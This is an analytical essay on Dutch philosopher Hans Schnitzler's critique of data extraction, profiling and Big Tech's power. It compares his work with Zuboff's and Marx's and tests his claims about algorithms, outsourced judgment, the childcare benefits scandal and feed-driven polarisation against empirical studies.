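# Hans Schnitzler's critique of surveillance, data extraction and algorithmic life

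## Who Schnitzler is and what he says is taken from users

Hans Schnitzler (born in The Hague in 1968) is a Dutch philosopher and columnist who writes about how digital technology affects its users. His central claim, set out in a 2015 book, is that the large internet companies have turned human consciousness into merchandise. What people attend to, feel, share and imagine becomes data that the companies make money from. Readers outside the Netherlands are more likely to know this criticism from the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff and her term "surveillance capitalism", an economy in which companies take human experience as free raw material, turn it into behavioural data and sell predictions made from it.

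Schnitzler studied philosophy at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, where he also teaches, and used to write a column for the daily newspaper de Volkskrant. Since 2015 he has taught at the Bildung Academie in Amsterdam, which teachers and students founded because they were unhappy with the narrowing of higher education. He began a regular column for the journalistic platform Follow the Money on 1 January 2017, according to *Hans Schnitzler*, a profile by Waag, an Amsterdam institute for technology and society.

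Schnitzler published *Het digitale proletariaat* (The Digital Proletariat) in early 2015. *Kleine filosofie van de digitale onthouding* (A Little Philosophy of Digital Abstinence, 2017) grew out of an exercise in which his students spent a week offline, and was revised in 2023 as *Digitale detox*. *Wij nihilisten* (We Nihilists, 2021) uses Nietzsche to explain why people took to the technology so readily. The bookseller De Slegte lists two further titles for 2024: *De mens, de machine & de therapeut*, on what makes a human life worthy of the name in an age of intelligent machines, and *Filosofie van de kroeg*, a philosophical pub crawl.

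These are essays, and Schnitzler does not present them as research. Waag's profile describes the 2015 book as "pamphletistic". In *Wij nihilisten*, Schnitzler (2021) uses the same word for his own text and warns that it is speculative and associative in places. He argues mostly by analogy, and the main analogy in the 2015 book is with the factory.

### The digital proletariat

Schnitzler compares the digital economy to the industrial age, when workers without property operated machines that belonged to someone else. The owner kept the product, and the workers went home worn out. In BookBeat's description of *Het digitale proletariaat*, information processors have replaced factory workers, the owners of large data stores have replaced the great industrialists, and "megaservers" have replaced the machines. In this account, industry once reorganised labour and now reorganises the mind, so mental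 exhaustion follows physical exhaustion, and mental pollution follows the pollution of air and water. Schnitzler was still using the image of pollution in 2021, when he wrote of the poisoned climate of the digital habitat.

Schnitzler defines the digital proletarian as any person whose entire consciousness, including attention, emotions, friendships, ideas and fantasies, has become a commodity. This is much wider than "information processor", which could simply mean an office employee, because nobody needs a job to qualify. For example, two friends who message each other every evening leave a record of who knows whom, how often they talk and what interests them. A platform can use that record to group them with similar people and sell advertisers access to the group.

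The claim is accurate about attention, since advertisers pay for a place in front of people's eyes. "Entire" is harder to take literally for ideas and fantasies, which reach a company only as far as people type them, click on them or otherwise give them away. Even then, the company holds only a trace of them.

Schnitzler's digital proletarian stands to lose *handelingsbekwaamheid*, the ability to act. In Dutch law, the word means the capacity to perform binding acts, which young children and people under guardianship lack, so it suggests adults who have become wards. The digital proletarian also stands to lose *levenskennis*, or knowledge of life, the practical sense of how to live that people acquire by living. Years later, in VU Magazine's interview *Suffering under the yoke of technology*, Schnitzler gave the example of a population that dutifully completes its 10,000 steps and opens an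 app to find out how it slept, which he fears. Such people rely on the app for one of the most elementary judgments a person can make, how rested they feel.

When both capacities are gone, proletarianisation is "total". Just as the weaver's skill passed into the loom, people lose the skill of running their own lives. Schnitzler has kept returning to this idea. Schnitzler (2017) asks in *Kleine filosofie van de digitale onthouding* how far life in a digital environment is compatible with self-determination and the ability to act, and *De mens, de machine & de therapeut* again deals with the outsourcing of human abilities to machines.

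The 2015 book found a ready audience. Schnitzler gives part of the credit to Edward Snowden, the former contractor who disclosed the mass surveillance programmes of the American intelligence services in 2013. In Schnitzler's view, this prepared people for a more critical account of the information society. A profile of Zuboff in New Left Review also traces the "techlash", the public turn against the technology companies, to Snowden, and adds that the political establishment became seriously worried only after the upsets of 2016. Schnitzler's book appeared between the two dates, which supports his account. But Snowden's disclosures concerned the state. They gave people reason to fear large stores of private data, whoever held them, and had little to do with the idea that Google's users form a class.

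### Zuboff's surveillance capitalism

Zuboff is the better guide to how the business works, step by step. She is a social psychologist who became known in 1988 for a study of computerised workplaces, and her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* appeared in 2019. *Caveat Usor*, a later chapter that condenses her theory, starts from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued in 1944 that the market economy rested on three fictions: that human life could be traded as labour, nature as land, and exchange as money. Zuboff adds a fourth, that private human experience can be freely taken as raw material.

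Suppose a woman types "knee pain after running" into Google. Her sore knee and her worry are the experience, which the search turns into behavioural data: the words, the time, the place, the device, the link she opens and how soon she comes back to try another. Google needs some of this data to answer her and to improve its results for other people. Zuboff calls the rest behavioural surplus. People give it off without noticing, and Zuboff's examples include their exclamation points, the colour saturation of their photographs and the stoop of their shoulders.

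The company then feeds the surplus into software that predicts, in the knee example, how likely the woman is to click on each advertisement that could appear beside her results. According to Zuboff, Google's leaders turned to such estimates after the dot-com crash, when investors were losing confidence and the company had to raise its advertising revenue quickly. Facebook later reported that its own system made more than six million predictions a second.

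A maker of knee braces then pays to reach people who will probably click. Zuboff calls the places where this happens "human futures markets", because they trade in bets on what people will do. The woman is not a party to the sale. Zuboff writes that the predictions "are about individuals but are not for individuals".

The last step is the most contested. A company that sells forecasts of behaviour does better if it can help them come true, and Zuboff argues that competition therefore pushes companies from watching people to "tuning" and "herding" them. Adverts for the brace might appear on other websites the woman visits, at the hour when she usually shops. If she clicks, she produces new data and the sequence starts again. People dispute how much such nudging changes behaviour, but companies have a clear commercial motive to try it.

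Zuboff reports that Google worked out this system between 2000 and 2004, and that its revenue grew by 3,590 per cent in that period. She calls the increase the "surveillance dividend", which probably gives surveillance too much credit. Google can choose an advertisement for knee braces from the search words "knee pain" alone, with no record of who typed them, and this simpler sort of advertising accounted for a good part of its early income. The figure is good evidence that search advertising made money, but weaker evidence for the value of personal profiles.

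### Worker or raw material

Schnitzler's book came out four years before Zuboff's, but it did not precede all of her theory, because she had been publishing articles on the subject in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* since 2013. He has since adopted her term "surveillance capitalism". In *Wij nihilisten* he reprints an angry tweet he wrote in 2019, which opens with the one-word question "Surveillancekapitalisme?" He was responding to a lecturer in public relations who had told *de Volkskrant* that the loss of privacy was a reasonable trade-off.

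Schnitzler and Zuboff both hold that companies have brought people's inner lives into the market, but they differ on the user's role. In 2015 Schnitzler described the user as a kind of worker, who is active all day and tired by the end of it. Zuboff describes the user as the raw material that the industry extracts.

The choice affects which remedy makes sense. Workers can organise, stop work and demand a share of the proceeds. But if the problem is that companies take from people's lives without permission, a share of the proceeds would not solve it, and the natural demand is for a right to refuse. Zuboff therefore wants new legal rights, which she calls epistemic rights, to know about one's own life and to decide who else may know. Her model is the case of Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer whose name still brought up a notice about the foreclosure of his home long after he had settled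 the matter. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld his right to have Google remove the link. Zuboff writes that digital society will fight over a "division of learning", as industrial society fought over the division of labour.

This brings Zuboff closer to Schnitzler than their different metaphors suggest, because his proletarian also loses knowledge. But Zuboff describes a gap between the company, which knows a great deal about the user, and the user, who knows almost nothing about the company, while Schnitzler describes a loss within the person. A law that opened every company's files to the public would close much of Zuboff's gap, but it wouldn't help a man who needs an app to tell him how he slept.

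Schnitzler does not always describe the user as a worker. In 2021 he calls the user *bouwstof*, or building material, for data-hungry technology giants, which is close to Zuboff's description. A few lines later, he says social media press the individual into a mould and turn him out as a uniform sausage, and then he describes the user as a browsing animal that keeps the treadmill going. Treating the user as material, product and motor in turn is untidy as class analysis, but the treadmill image matters for his later work because someone who keeps the machine running can share the blame for it.

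### How far Marx's proletariat fits

NRC Handelsblad's reviewer called the 2015 analysis "Marxist-tinted" and named Marx among the thinkers Schnitzler cites, along with Immanuel Kant, the critical theorist Herbert Marcuse and the contemporary German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. De Bezige Bij's author page *Hans Schnitzler* quotes the review. The word "tinted" seems about right. New Left Review says Zuboff's book sounds "somewhat Marxish" and notes that Barack Obama approved of it.

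For Marx, proletarians own no means of production and must therefore sell their capacity to work to live. The employer pays them less than the value they produce and keeps the difference. Two parts of this apply well to users. The companies own the servers, the software and the accumulated data, and they keep the money. A user could do little with a private copy of her own search history, because most of its predictive value comes from being pooled with millions of others. The loss of skill also has a precedent in the *Communist Manifesto*, where Marx and Engels wrote that the worker had become an appendage of the machine.

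Marx's measure of exploitation cannot be applied to users, because they receive no wage. He divided surplus value by wages. If a worker spends four hours of an eight-hour day producing the equivalent of his pay and four producing for the owner, the rate is 4/4, or 100 per cent. For a user, the divisor is zero. A free search engine or e-mail account could be counted as payment in kind, but it cannot be used to pay the rent. Zuboff makes a related point about Henry Ford, whose five-dollar daily wage gave workers enough to buy his cars. Mass production needed its workers to prosper, while a company that sells predictions to other companies does not need its users to.

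The user doesn't sell any labour either. The woman with the sore knee was trying to find out about her knee, and the data was a by-product. The theorist Tiziana Terranova argued in her 2000 essay "Free Labor" that what users do online is still work, and *Don't let the numbers get to you* (Hard and Olk, 2019) returned to the essay with her. Her argument is persuasive about people who write reviews, moderate forums or post videos, because many platforms would be empty without them. It is much less persuasive about a phone that logs its owner's location overnight. Schnitzler's idea of the user as a worker therefore fits the content people make, but the traces they leave are closer to what Zuboff calls raw material.

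In the same year as Schnitzler's book, the Canadian media scholar Nick Dyer-Witheford published *Cyber-Proletariat*, which uses "proletariat" in something close to Marx's sense. The book is about people in precarious jobs, and Timo Daum, who interviewed Dyer-Witheford, summarises its subject as the growing gap between them and a wealthy elite. A definition that includes everyone with a social media account puts a well-paid programmer in the same class as a food courier, and hides a difference that Marx would have thought decisive.

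Marx also expected the proletariat to act, because he thought workers brought together in factories would come to see their common interest and fight for it. Hutnyk's *Proletarianisation* makes this point against the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who applied the term to new media. Hutnyk argues that proletarianisation is a resource when it is tied to class consciousness and struggle, and that without them talk of it declines into "forlorn complaint". Schnitzler is open to the same objection, though he is not Hutnyk's target. His proletarians sit alone with their screens and are losing the ability to act. In an interview with Schnitzler in early 2015, the poet and journalist Wim Brands sighed that we stand by and watch, and Schnitzler thought the remark still held six years later.

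Finally, a user can leave, whereas a factory worker who walked out risked hunger. Schnitzler told VU Magazine that he manages without a smartphone, though not always easily, and that he still ends up on Twitter on his computer. Leaving has become harder, because people now use their phones to pay and to check in to public transport, as he notes in *Voorwoord bij de zesde druk*, the foreword to *Digitale detox*. Leaving a platform may not end the collection of data, either. In 2018 Jim Hackett, then head of Ford, spoke of the data Ford could get from the 100 million people in its vehicles, and of combining it with what its lending arm already had on borrowers' income, employer and marriage. A driver in that position could delete all his accounts and still supply data on the way to work.

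## His argument that profiling and algorithms limit freedom and judgment

Most people stay on the platforms, and Schnitzler's argument about freedom concerns them. In *Wij nihilisten* he describes an internet user who celebrates personal freedom as the highest good and meanwhile lets algorithms squeeze him into a digital corset. Schnitzler calls this a paradox. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

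1. Users prize self-determination and their own individuality.
2. They submit voluntarily to algorithms that categorise, standardise and steer them.
3. This makes them more alike and less critical.
4. People who become more alike and less critical in this way are less free, even if they chose it.
5. Users are therefore giving up, by their own choice, the freedom they say they value most.

Researchers can test much of this. They can survey people about whether they value self-determination, and run experiments to measure whether recommendations make people more alike. But no experiment can show that a loss someone has chosen is still a loss of freedom, because that depends on what freedom is.

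If freedom means only the absence of interference, a user who accepts the terms and enjoys the feed has lost nothing. De Ridder (2021), in *Marktfalen big tech bedreigt menselijke keuzevrijheid*, uses a much more demanding definition: people should be able to weigh, decide and act independently of others and of their surroundings. By that standard, algorithms clearly limit freedom, but so do a friend's advice and the front page of a newspaper. Schnitzler needs a definition between these two, perhaps that influence reduces freedom when it works in ways people cannot see and would reject if they could. This fits his concern with self-determination and distinguishes a friend's advice from an algorithmic feed. It also weakens his conclusion, because a user who learned how the feed works and still liked it would be free.

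Schnitzler also writes that the user submits voluntarily to the *dwang* (compulsion) of the algorithms, but it is hard to see how submission can be both fully voluntary and fully compelled. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in *Digital Addiction* (2022) that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use among the Americans they studied. On that estimate, people want most, but far from all, of their social media use.

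Sometimes one person chooses to use a device that collects another person's data. Schnitzler recalls a radio debate in which the lecturer he had attacked on Twitter said he tracked his daughters through his smartphone and was extremely satisfied with it. The father's satisfaction does not show whether his daughters had agreed.

### Does personalisation make people alike?

Schnitzler describes users as pressed into a mould, but an obvious objection is that personalisation does the opposite. A man who watches two videos about tiny houses gets more of them, while his neighbour gets football, so their screens have less in common than two television sets did in 1975.

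In a randomised experiment published in 2019, Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar tested a version of this question on the website of a large North American retailer. Some customers saw recommendations based on what similar customers had bought, and others did not. The recommendations led individuals to explore a wider range of products but led similar people to the same ones, so overall sales became more concentrated. This gives Schnitzler some support, because a person can feel that her tastes are broadening while they converge with those of her group. But shopping is a small part of a personality, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone became less critical.

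In his interview with VU Magazine, Schnitzler gives a different reason to expect conformity. He says people will start to look alike because they are fed data and adjust their lives to it. This can happen without a recommendation system. If a million people wear a step counter and all aim for 10,000 steps, they have adopted the same standard for a good day. This version of his idea is more convincing because it explains how a device that measures each person separately can still push everyone in the same direction.

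### Steps, sleep and the outsourcing of judgment

Schnitzler also uses the step counter and the sleep app as examples of lost judgment, because people come to treat the readings as an authority. He speaks of "algorithmic oracles" and sometimes fears that obeying them will turn people into robots. In *Wij nihilisten* he connects this habit to what he calls dataism, the belief that numbers can capture life and spreadsheets can manage it.

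A small experiment suggests that his worry about sleep apps is reasonable. In 2018 the sleep researcher Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues gave 63 people with insomnia a wrist device and showed them invented readings. Those told they had slept badly reported worse mood and more sleepiness during the day than those told they had slept well. The false readings affected how they felt, which is close to what Schnitzler describes. The participants already worried about their sleep, so the effect may be smaller in other people.

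The 10,000-step target goes back to a Japanese pedometer of the 1960s whose name meant "ten-thousand-step meter". The round number helped to sell the product, and many people now follow it as if it were medical advice.

There are sensible reasons to use these devices, though. In *De prijs van een surveillancesamenleving* (2021), the Rathenau Instituut, which studies the social effects of technology for the Dutch parliament and public, counts a Fitbit among the relatively innocent forms of surveillance. People buy a step counter because they want to walk more, so one that gets them walking serves their own goal. Feeling rested is also not always a reliable sign of good sleep. A man with sleep apnoea, whose breathing stops repeatedly during the night, may think he sleeps well until a measurement shows otherwise.

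Schnitzler accepts part of this. He told VU Magazine that technologies strengthen mental and physical capacities people already have, and that a smartphone gives people more opportunities to communicate. So his objection must be to a particular way of using devices. Someone who checks a sleep app for a month, learns that late coffee keeps her awake and then deletes the app has gained judgment, but the same app can weaken the judgment of someone who comes to need it to say how he slept.

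Schnitzler takes up the subject again in his 2024 book *De mens, de machine & de therapeut*. According to BookBeat's description, he presents human history as a gradual merging of people and machines, until people become cyborgs. He invites the reader to join him in "technotherapy", exploring the past to find out where the fascination with technology comes from and which fears and dreams cyberspace addresses. He also asks whether the difference between real and fake still has meaning in a world of virtual reality and deepfakes.

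Deepfakes are the only product of generative AI that BookBeat mentions, and the question about them concerns truth more than judgment. The argument about outsourcing would seem to apply even more to chatbots, which can take over writing, summarising and weighing reasons, but that case has come from other authors. In a lecture on education, Van Dijck (2026) argues that handing skills to machines makes people ever more dependent on them, and she includes ChatGPT and Gemini among these tools. Simanowski goes further in *Fortschrittsfalle KI*, claiming that early studies show AI making people more stupid, because those who use it more think less actively and eventually lose the ability to think critically.

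"More stupid" is too strong, but people do seem to lose some skill when they rely on AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in about 28 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in about 22 per cent. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop.

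### The childcare benefits scandal

When VU Magazine asked Schnitzler what the worst outcome of the current path would be, he pointed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. He said the scandal was also a consequence of profiling in systems that are hardly transparent. He called it extreme hyper-stereotyping and said it reduced people to the data they generate.

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the amount later. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It combined indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, into a risk score. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores but could not see why the model had scored them so high.

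Suppose a year of childcare cost 12,000 euros, of which the state paid 10,000 and the mother was supposed to pay 2,000. Under the law as the authority applied it, if she could prove only 1,500 euros of her payments, she could have to repay the whole 10,000. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in these cases, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of an ordinary payment plan.

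The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had low incomes or a migration background. Some lost their homes or jobs, and families broke up because of the debts.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it 2.75 million euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice), that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, also found that all three branches of the state had failed and warned that it could happen again.

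The benefits scandal supports much of what Schnitzler says about profiling. The state treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and gave its officials a score they could not explain to the people concerned. Schnitzler had already objected in *Wij nihilisten* that data profiling hits minorities and people in deprived neighbourhoods hardest, and that algorithms reinforce racist and sexist prejudice.

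The algorithm was only partly to blame. Radboud University's *Algoritmes aan de macht* (2026), an announcement for a public event, describes the scandal as a case in which AI with discriminatory algorithms marked people as suspects, but this omits the parents whom officials selected themselves. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped the payments of hundreds of families who used them, without first establishing what each family had done. Those parents faced the same ruinous demands. If the law had allowed proportionate repayment, a wrongly flagged mother would have had an unpleasant inspection and perhaps a bill for a few hundred euros.

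The case is weaker still as evidence about platforms. The tax authority was not selling advertisements or trying to keep parents on a website. It worked largely from official records, which people have to supply, so the case lacks the voluntary submission in Schnitzler's freedom paradox. The parents also did not become more alike. The state harmed them by putting them in a category and acting on it, which it could do because it had powers that Facebook lacks.

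### How well steering works

Schnitzler's claims about platforms depend more on the idea that algorithms change what people do. The Rathenau Instituut divides surveillance into observing people and steering them, and argues that AI has become very good at observing but often predicts poorly. It writes that companies would have almost unimaginable influence if they could steer what people read, buy and vote for, but it questions whether they succeed.

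Its sources include experiments at Facebook by the marketing researcher Brett Gordon and colleagues on measuring the effect of advertisements. If Facebook shows the woman with the sore knee an advertisement for a brace because she is likely to buy one, and she does, the advertiser may count this as a success, although she might have bought the brace anyway. To find the advertisement's effect, researchers have to withhold it from a random group of similar people and compare the two groups. Across 15 such experiments, Gordon and colleagues found that the usual methods, which don't use random groups, often overstated the effect, sometimes several times over.

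Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer repeated the exercise in 2023 with 663 experiments. The median campaign raised early steps such as visits to a web page by 29 per cent, but outcomes such as purchases by only 5 per cent. At that rate, if 100 people in a group would buy the brace without seeing an advertisement, about 105 would buy it after seeing one, so nearly all the buyers would have bought it anyway.

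An effect of five per cent can still be worth a lot of money, and personal data helps to produce it. In experiments with a very large number of advertisers on Meta, Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues tested what happened when the company could not use data from other websites and apps to target advertisements. They estimated that the median cost of winning an additional customer would rise from about 44 to 60 dollars. Both this study and the one with 663 experiments had authors at Meta, which has an interest in showing that its advertising works, although that makes the modest effect on purchases more believable. Profiling seems to make money mainly by finding the few people whom an advertisement can persuade, which does not require companies to have much power over everyone else.

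Tailoring the message itself may add less persuasive power than people fear. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, some of them adapted to the reader's personal characteristics. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not measurably more so than the general ones. The study tested single messages from GPT-4, now an old model, so the result may not hold for newer models or for months of conversation with a chatbot that remembers its user.

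Platforms also steer people in ways other than advertising. A feed that starts the next video automatically can take up another half hour of the evening without changing anyone's opinion. The estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use suggests that platforms influence people's time more than their purchases. This is probably the best evidence for Schnitzler's "compulsion", though it concerns a habit, and self-control problems do not explain most use.

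If steering has little effect, the freedom paradox is weakened most. Users who mostly buy and believe what they would have anyway have not given up much self-determination, at least if freedom depends on what actually happens to them. Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, hold that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, whether or not that person uses it. On this view, a company that can change what a billion people see without asking them limits their freedom even when it changes nothing. Schnitzler could use this argument, but he would then have to say less about uniformity among users and more about who controls the company.

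Schnitzler's criticism of profiling does not depend on algorithms strongly steering people's behaviour. A mother can lose her allowance because of a wrong score, even if her behaviour does not change. His argument about judgment is also largely independent of such steering, because a man can check his sleep app simply to know how he slept, without anyone manipulating him into it.

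## His view of Big Tech's power and its effect on democracy

Schnitzler calls the internet, and social media in particular, "radicalisation machines". In *Wij nihilisten* he writes that they undermine democracy, increase polarisation and spread conspiracy theories. He blames business models based on data, filter bubbles, and the almost unlimited power of a handful of companies.

The first two defects harm democracy through public debate. Citizens see false or hostile material, come to distrust one another and find it harder to settle their differences. The third can also do harm through institutions, when governments, health services and schools depend on a company that nobody elected. Schnitzler lists all three together, but they need different evidence, because a company could supply the software in every school without changing anyone's political opinions.

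Schnitzler's earlier criticism of Facebook was mostly about its users. In 2015 he presented a column at the Facebook Farewell Party, an evening about leaving the site. According to Schep's *The Facebook Farewell Party*, Schnitzler compared users to cows milked for their data in a dark server farm and called them junkies who enjoy each hit of social updates. *Wij nihilisten* had a more political origin. Schnitzler was rereading a study of nihilism in early 2017, as Donald Trump entered the White House, and saw in Trump a total indifference to truth and morality that digital life had made more acute.

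### Do platforms profit from anger?

Other Dutch critics shared this diagnosis, including the philosopher of technology Martijntje Smits. She told Klaasman (2020), in *Zo verloren we het internet (en zo kunnen we het terugkrijgen)*, that more polarising texts get more clicks, which makes polarisation profitable. This harms democracy only if hostile posts attract more engagement, platforms therefore show more of them, and people who see them become more hostile themselves.

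There is good evidence that ranking posts by engagement favours hostile ones. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a 2025 study of Twitter, compared the tweets the platform's algorithm selected with those users would have seen in chronological order. The selected tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more animosity towards political opponents (by 0.24). If anger follows a bell curve, the anger figure means that the average selected tweet was angrier than about two thirds of those in the chronological feed.

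It is less clear that platforms need this anger to make money. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. When they moved hostile posts down people's feeds, they found no significant change in the time people spent on X or how often people liked and shared posts. If that holds more widely, the companies could show fewer hostile posts without losing much money, and Schnitzler's "data business models" explain only part of the problem.

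### What happens when researchers change the feed

The best-known experiments took place during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months. In one, published in 2023, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and showed some of them about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no measurable change in polarisation or extreme views, and could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. In another, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave people a chronological feed, which made them use the platforms less but did not change their political attitudes.

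The researchers may have missed effects of Meta's ordinary algorithm, because the company had taken emergency measures against false and inflammatory content around the election. Many people nevertheless read the results as clearing Meta. Later experiments that did not need a platform's cooperation have produced more mixed results.

Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment on X in the summer of 2024 and published it in *Science* the following year. A browser extension intercepted the feeds of 1,256 Americans, and a language model identified posts that combined several signs of partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down in some people's feeds and adding more of them to others'. The researchers then asked participants how warmly they felt towards supporters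 of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

The researchers equate each change with roughly three years of the rise in American "affective polarisation", or dislike of the other party's supporters. This comparison makes a small effect sound large, and the margin of error for the first figure extends from almost nothing to about four degrees. Still, the effect went in both directions, as Schnitzler's theory would predict.

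A larger and longer experiment found a similar effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternative algorithms that, for example, promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. On average, these narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers' broader index of polarisation fell by only 0.03 standard deviations. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, which is further evidence that a less divisive feed need not hurt a platform's business.

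None of this is radicalisation in the ordinary sense. A voter can dislike the other party a little more without adopting extreme opinions or supporting violence, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, against 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological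 feed. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, and neither change altered affective polarisation.

The difference probably arose because the algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, whom they began to follow. People who follow an activist keep seeing his posts even in a chronological feed. This may also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook. They only switched an algorithm off, after it had had years to influence whom people followed.

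Gauthier and colleagues' result gives Schnitzler reason to worry about the companies' power, but his word "polarisation" describes it poorly. The algorithm pushed people in one direction, and the effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. The result also doesn't show that X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted this outcome. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content years before he bought the company.

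### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes

A filter bubble forms when an algorithm mostly shows people material they already agree with. Schnitzler also borrows the comedian Arjen Lubach's word *fabeltjesfuik*, roughly "fable trap", for the online world in which users are stuck. A *fuik* is a fish trap that is easy to enter and hard to leave, so the word is closer to what researchers call a rabbit hole, where each recommendation is more extreme than the last.

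Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested both ideas with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube. In three of the four experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some people saw three recommendations that took the same side as the first video, while others saw two from each side. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their opinions. In the fourth experiment, a sequence of increasingly extreme videos did not have the expected effect either. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, though, and the researchers say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small group of vulnerable people.

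On X, the algorithm sometimes weakens the filter bubble. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 5 per cent of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9 per cent in their algorithmic ones. The Democrats had created most of the bubble themselves by choosing whom to follow. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, published in 2026, suggests that the algorithm shows Democrats more posts that conflict with their values because they often reply to them. The study did not test this explanation experimentally, but the pattern is familiar. A woman who angrily corrects a post about vaccines every morning will probably find another one the next day. Her feed may well make her angrier, but it does not shield her from other views.

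Exposure to false news is also uneven. In a study of Twitter during the 2016 American election, Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to fake news sources. False news is therefore a small part of what most people see, but averages can hide a dangerous minority. In the spring of 2020, arsonists set fire to more than twenty phone masts in the Netherlands while a conspiracy theory linking 5G to the coronavirus was circulating online. A few dozen people can do that without any change in everyone else's opinions, and an experiment with a few thousand volunteers would probably miss them.

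### Why short experiments cannot settle the question

Schnitzler's claim is about whole societies over many years, while the experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals for weeks or months. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* why such experiments cannot simply be used to measure long-term effects on a society.

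People influence one another, so the effect on a society can differ from the sum of the effects on individuals. In a large American experiment, Facebook showed users that their friends had voted. This produced about 60,000 extra votes among those users and another 280,000 through their friends. A study of only the first group would have missed most of the effect. This influence also makes it harder to compare the groups in an experiment, because someone with a calmer feed may write calmer posts, which people in the control group then read.

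Removing a cause also does not always undo its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of people who have used a language app for years. If they stop for a week, they will still speak the language, but this does not mean the app taught them nothing. Short studies can even suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, and the benefits to their health appear only later.

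These arguments do not establish Schnitzler's claim, which needs other support, such as comparisons between countries. Influence between people can weaken an effect as well as strengthen it, and a short experiment that detects no effect is not evidence of a large long-term one.

Those comparisons count against the broadest form of the claim, that the internet in general is a radicalisation machine. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro traced affective polarisation in twelve rich democracies over four decades. It rose fastest in the United States and more slowly in five other countries, but fell in the remaining six, including Germany and Sweden, even though the internet spread in all twelve. Social media may still worsen polarisation where parties, news media or economic conditions have already divided people.

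Nearly all the feed experiments took place in the United States, where two parties dominate. Dislike of "the other party" is harder to define in the Netherlands, which has more than a dozen parties in parliament. The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim than Schnitzler's: feeds can make people somewhat more hostile or shift their opinions, by amounts that depend on the platform and the country.

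### What became of the pandemic examples

In *Wij nihilisten*, Schnitzler writes that technology companies used the coronavirus crisis to strengthen their grip on politics, government and education, and he gives several examples from 2020.

The first is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and still a major shareholder in its parent company. In May 2020 Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, asked him to lead a commission on how the state should change after the pandemic. Schmidt named telemedicine, remote learning and broadband as its first priorities. He did have a conflict of interest, since Google earns more when people do more online. But the commission could only advise, and its report in January 2021 led to little that resembled a takeover. The best-known result was a law requiring internet providers to offer poor households a connection for about 15 dollars a month.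 The providers fought it in court, and it took effect only in 2025.

Schnitzler also mentions "lucrative" contracts that Amazon won in Australia and Canada. In Australia, the company stored the data from COVIDSafe, the government's contact-tracing app. Parliament made it a crime to move the data abroad or use it for other purposes. The app cost more than 21 million Australian dollars but found only two infected people whom human contact tracers had missed, and the government shut it down in 2022. In Canada, Amazon helped to distribute protective equipment that the government had bought, and said it did so at cost. "Lucrative" seems wrong for the Canadian contract, although the work may have brought Amazon goodwill.

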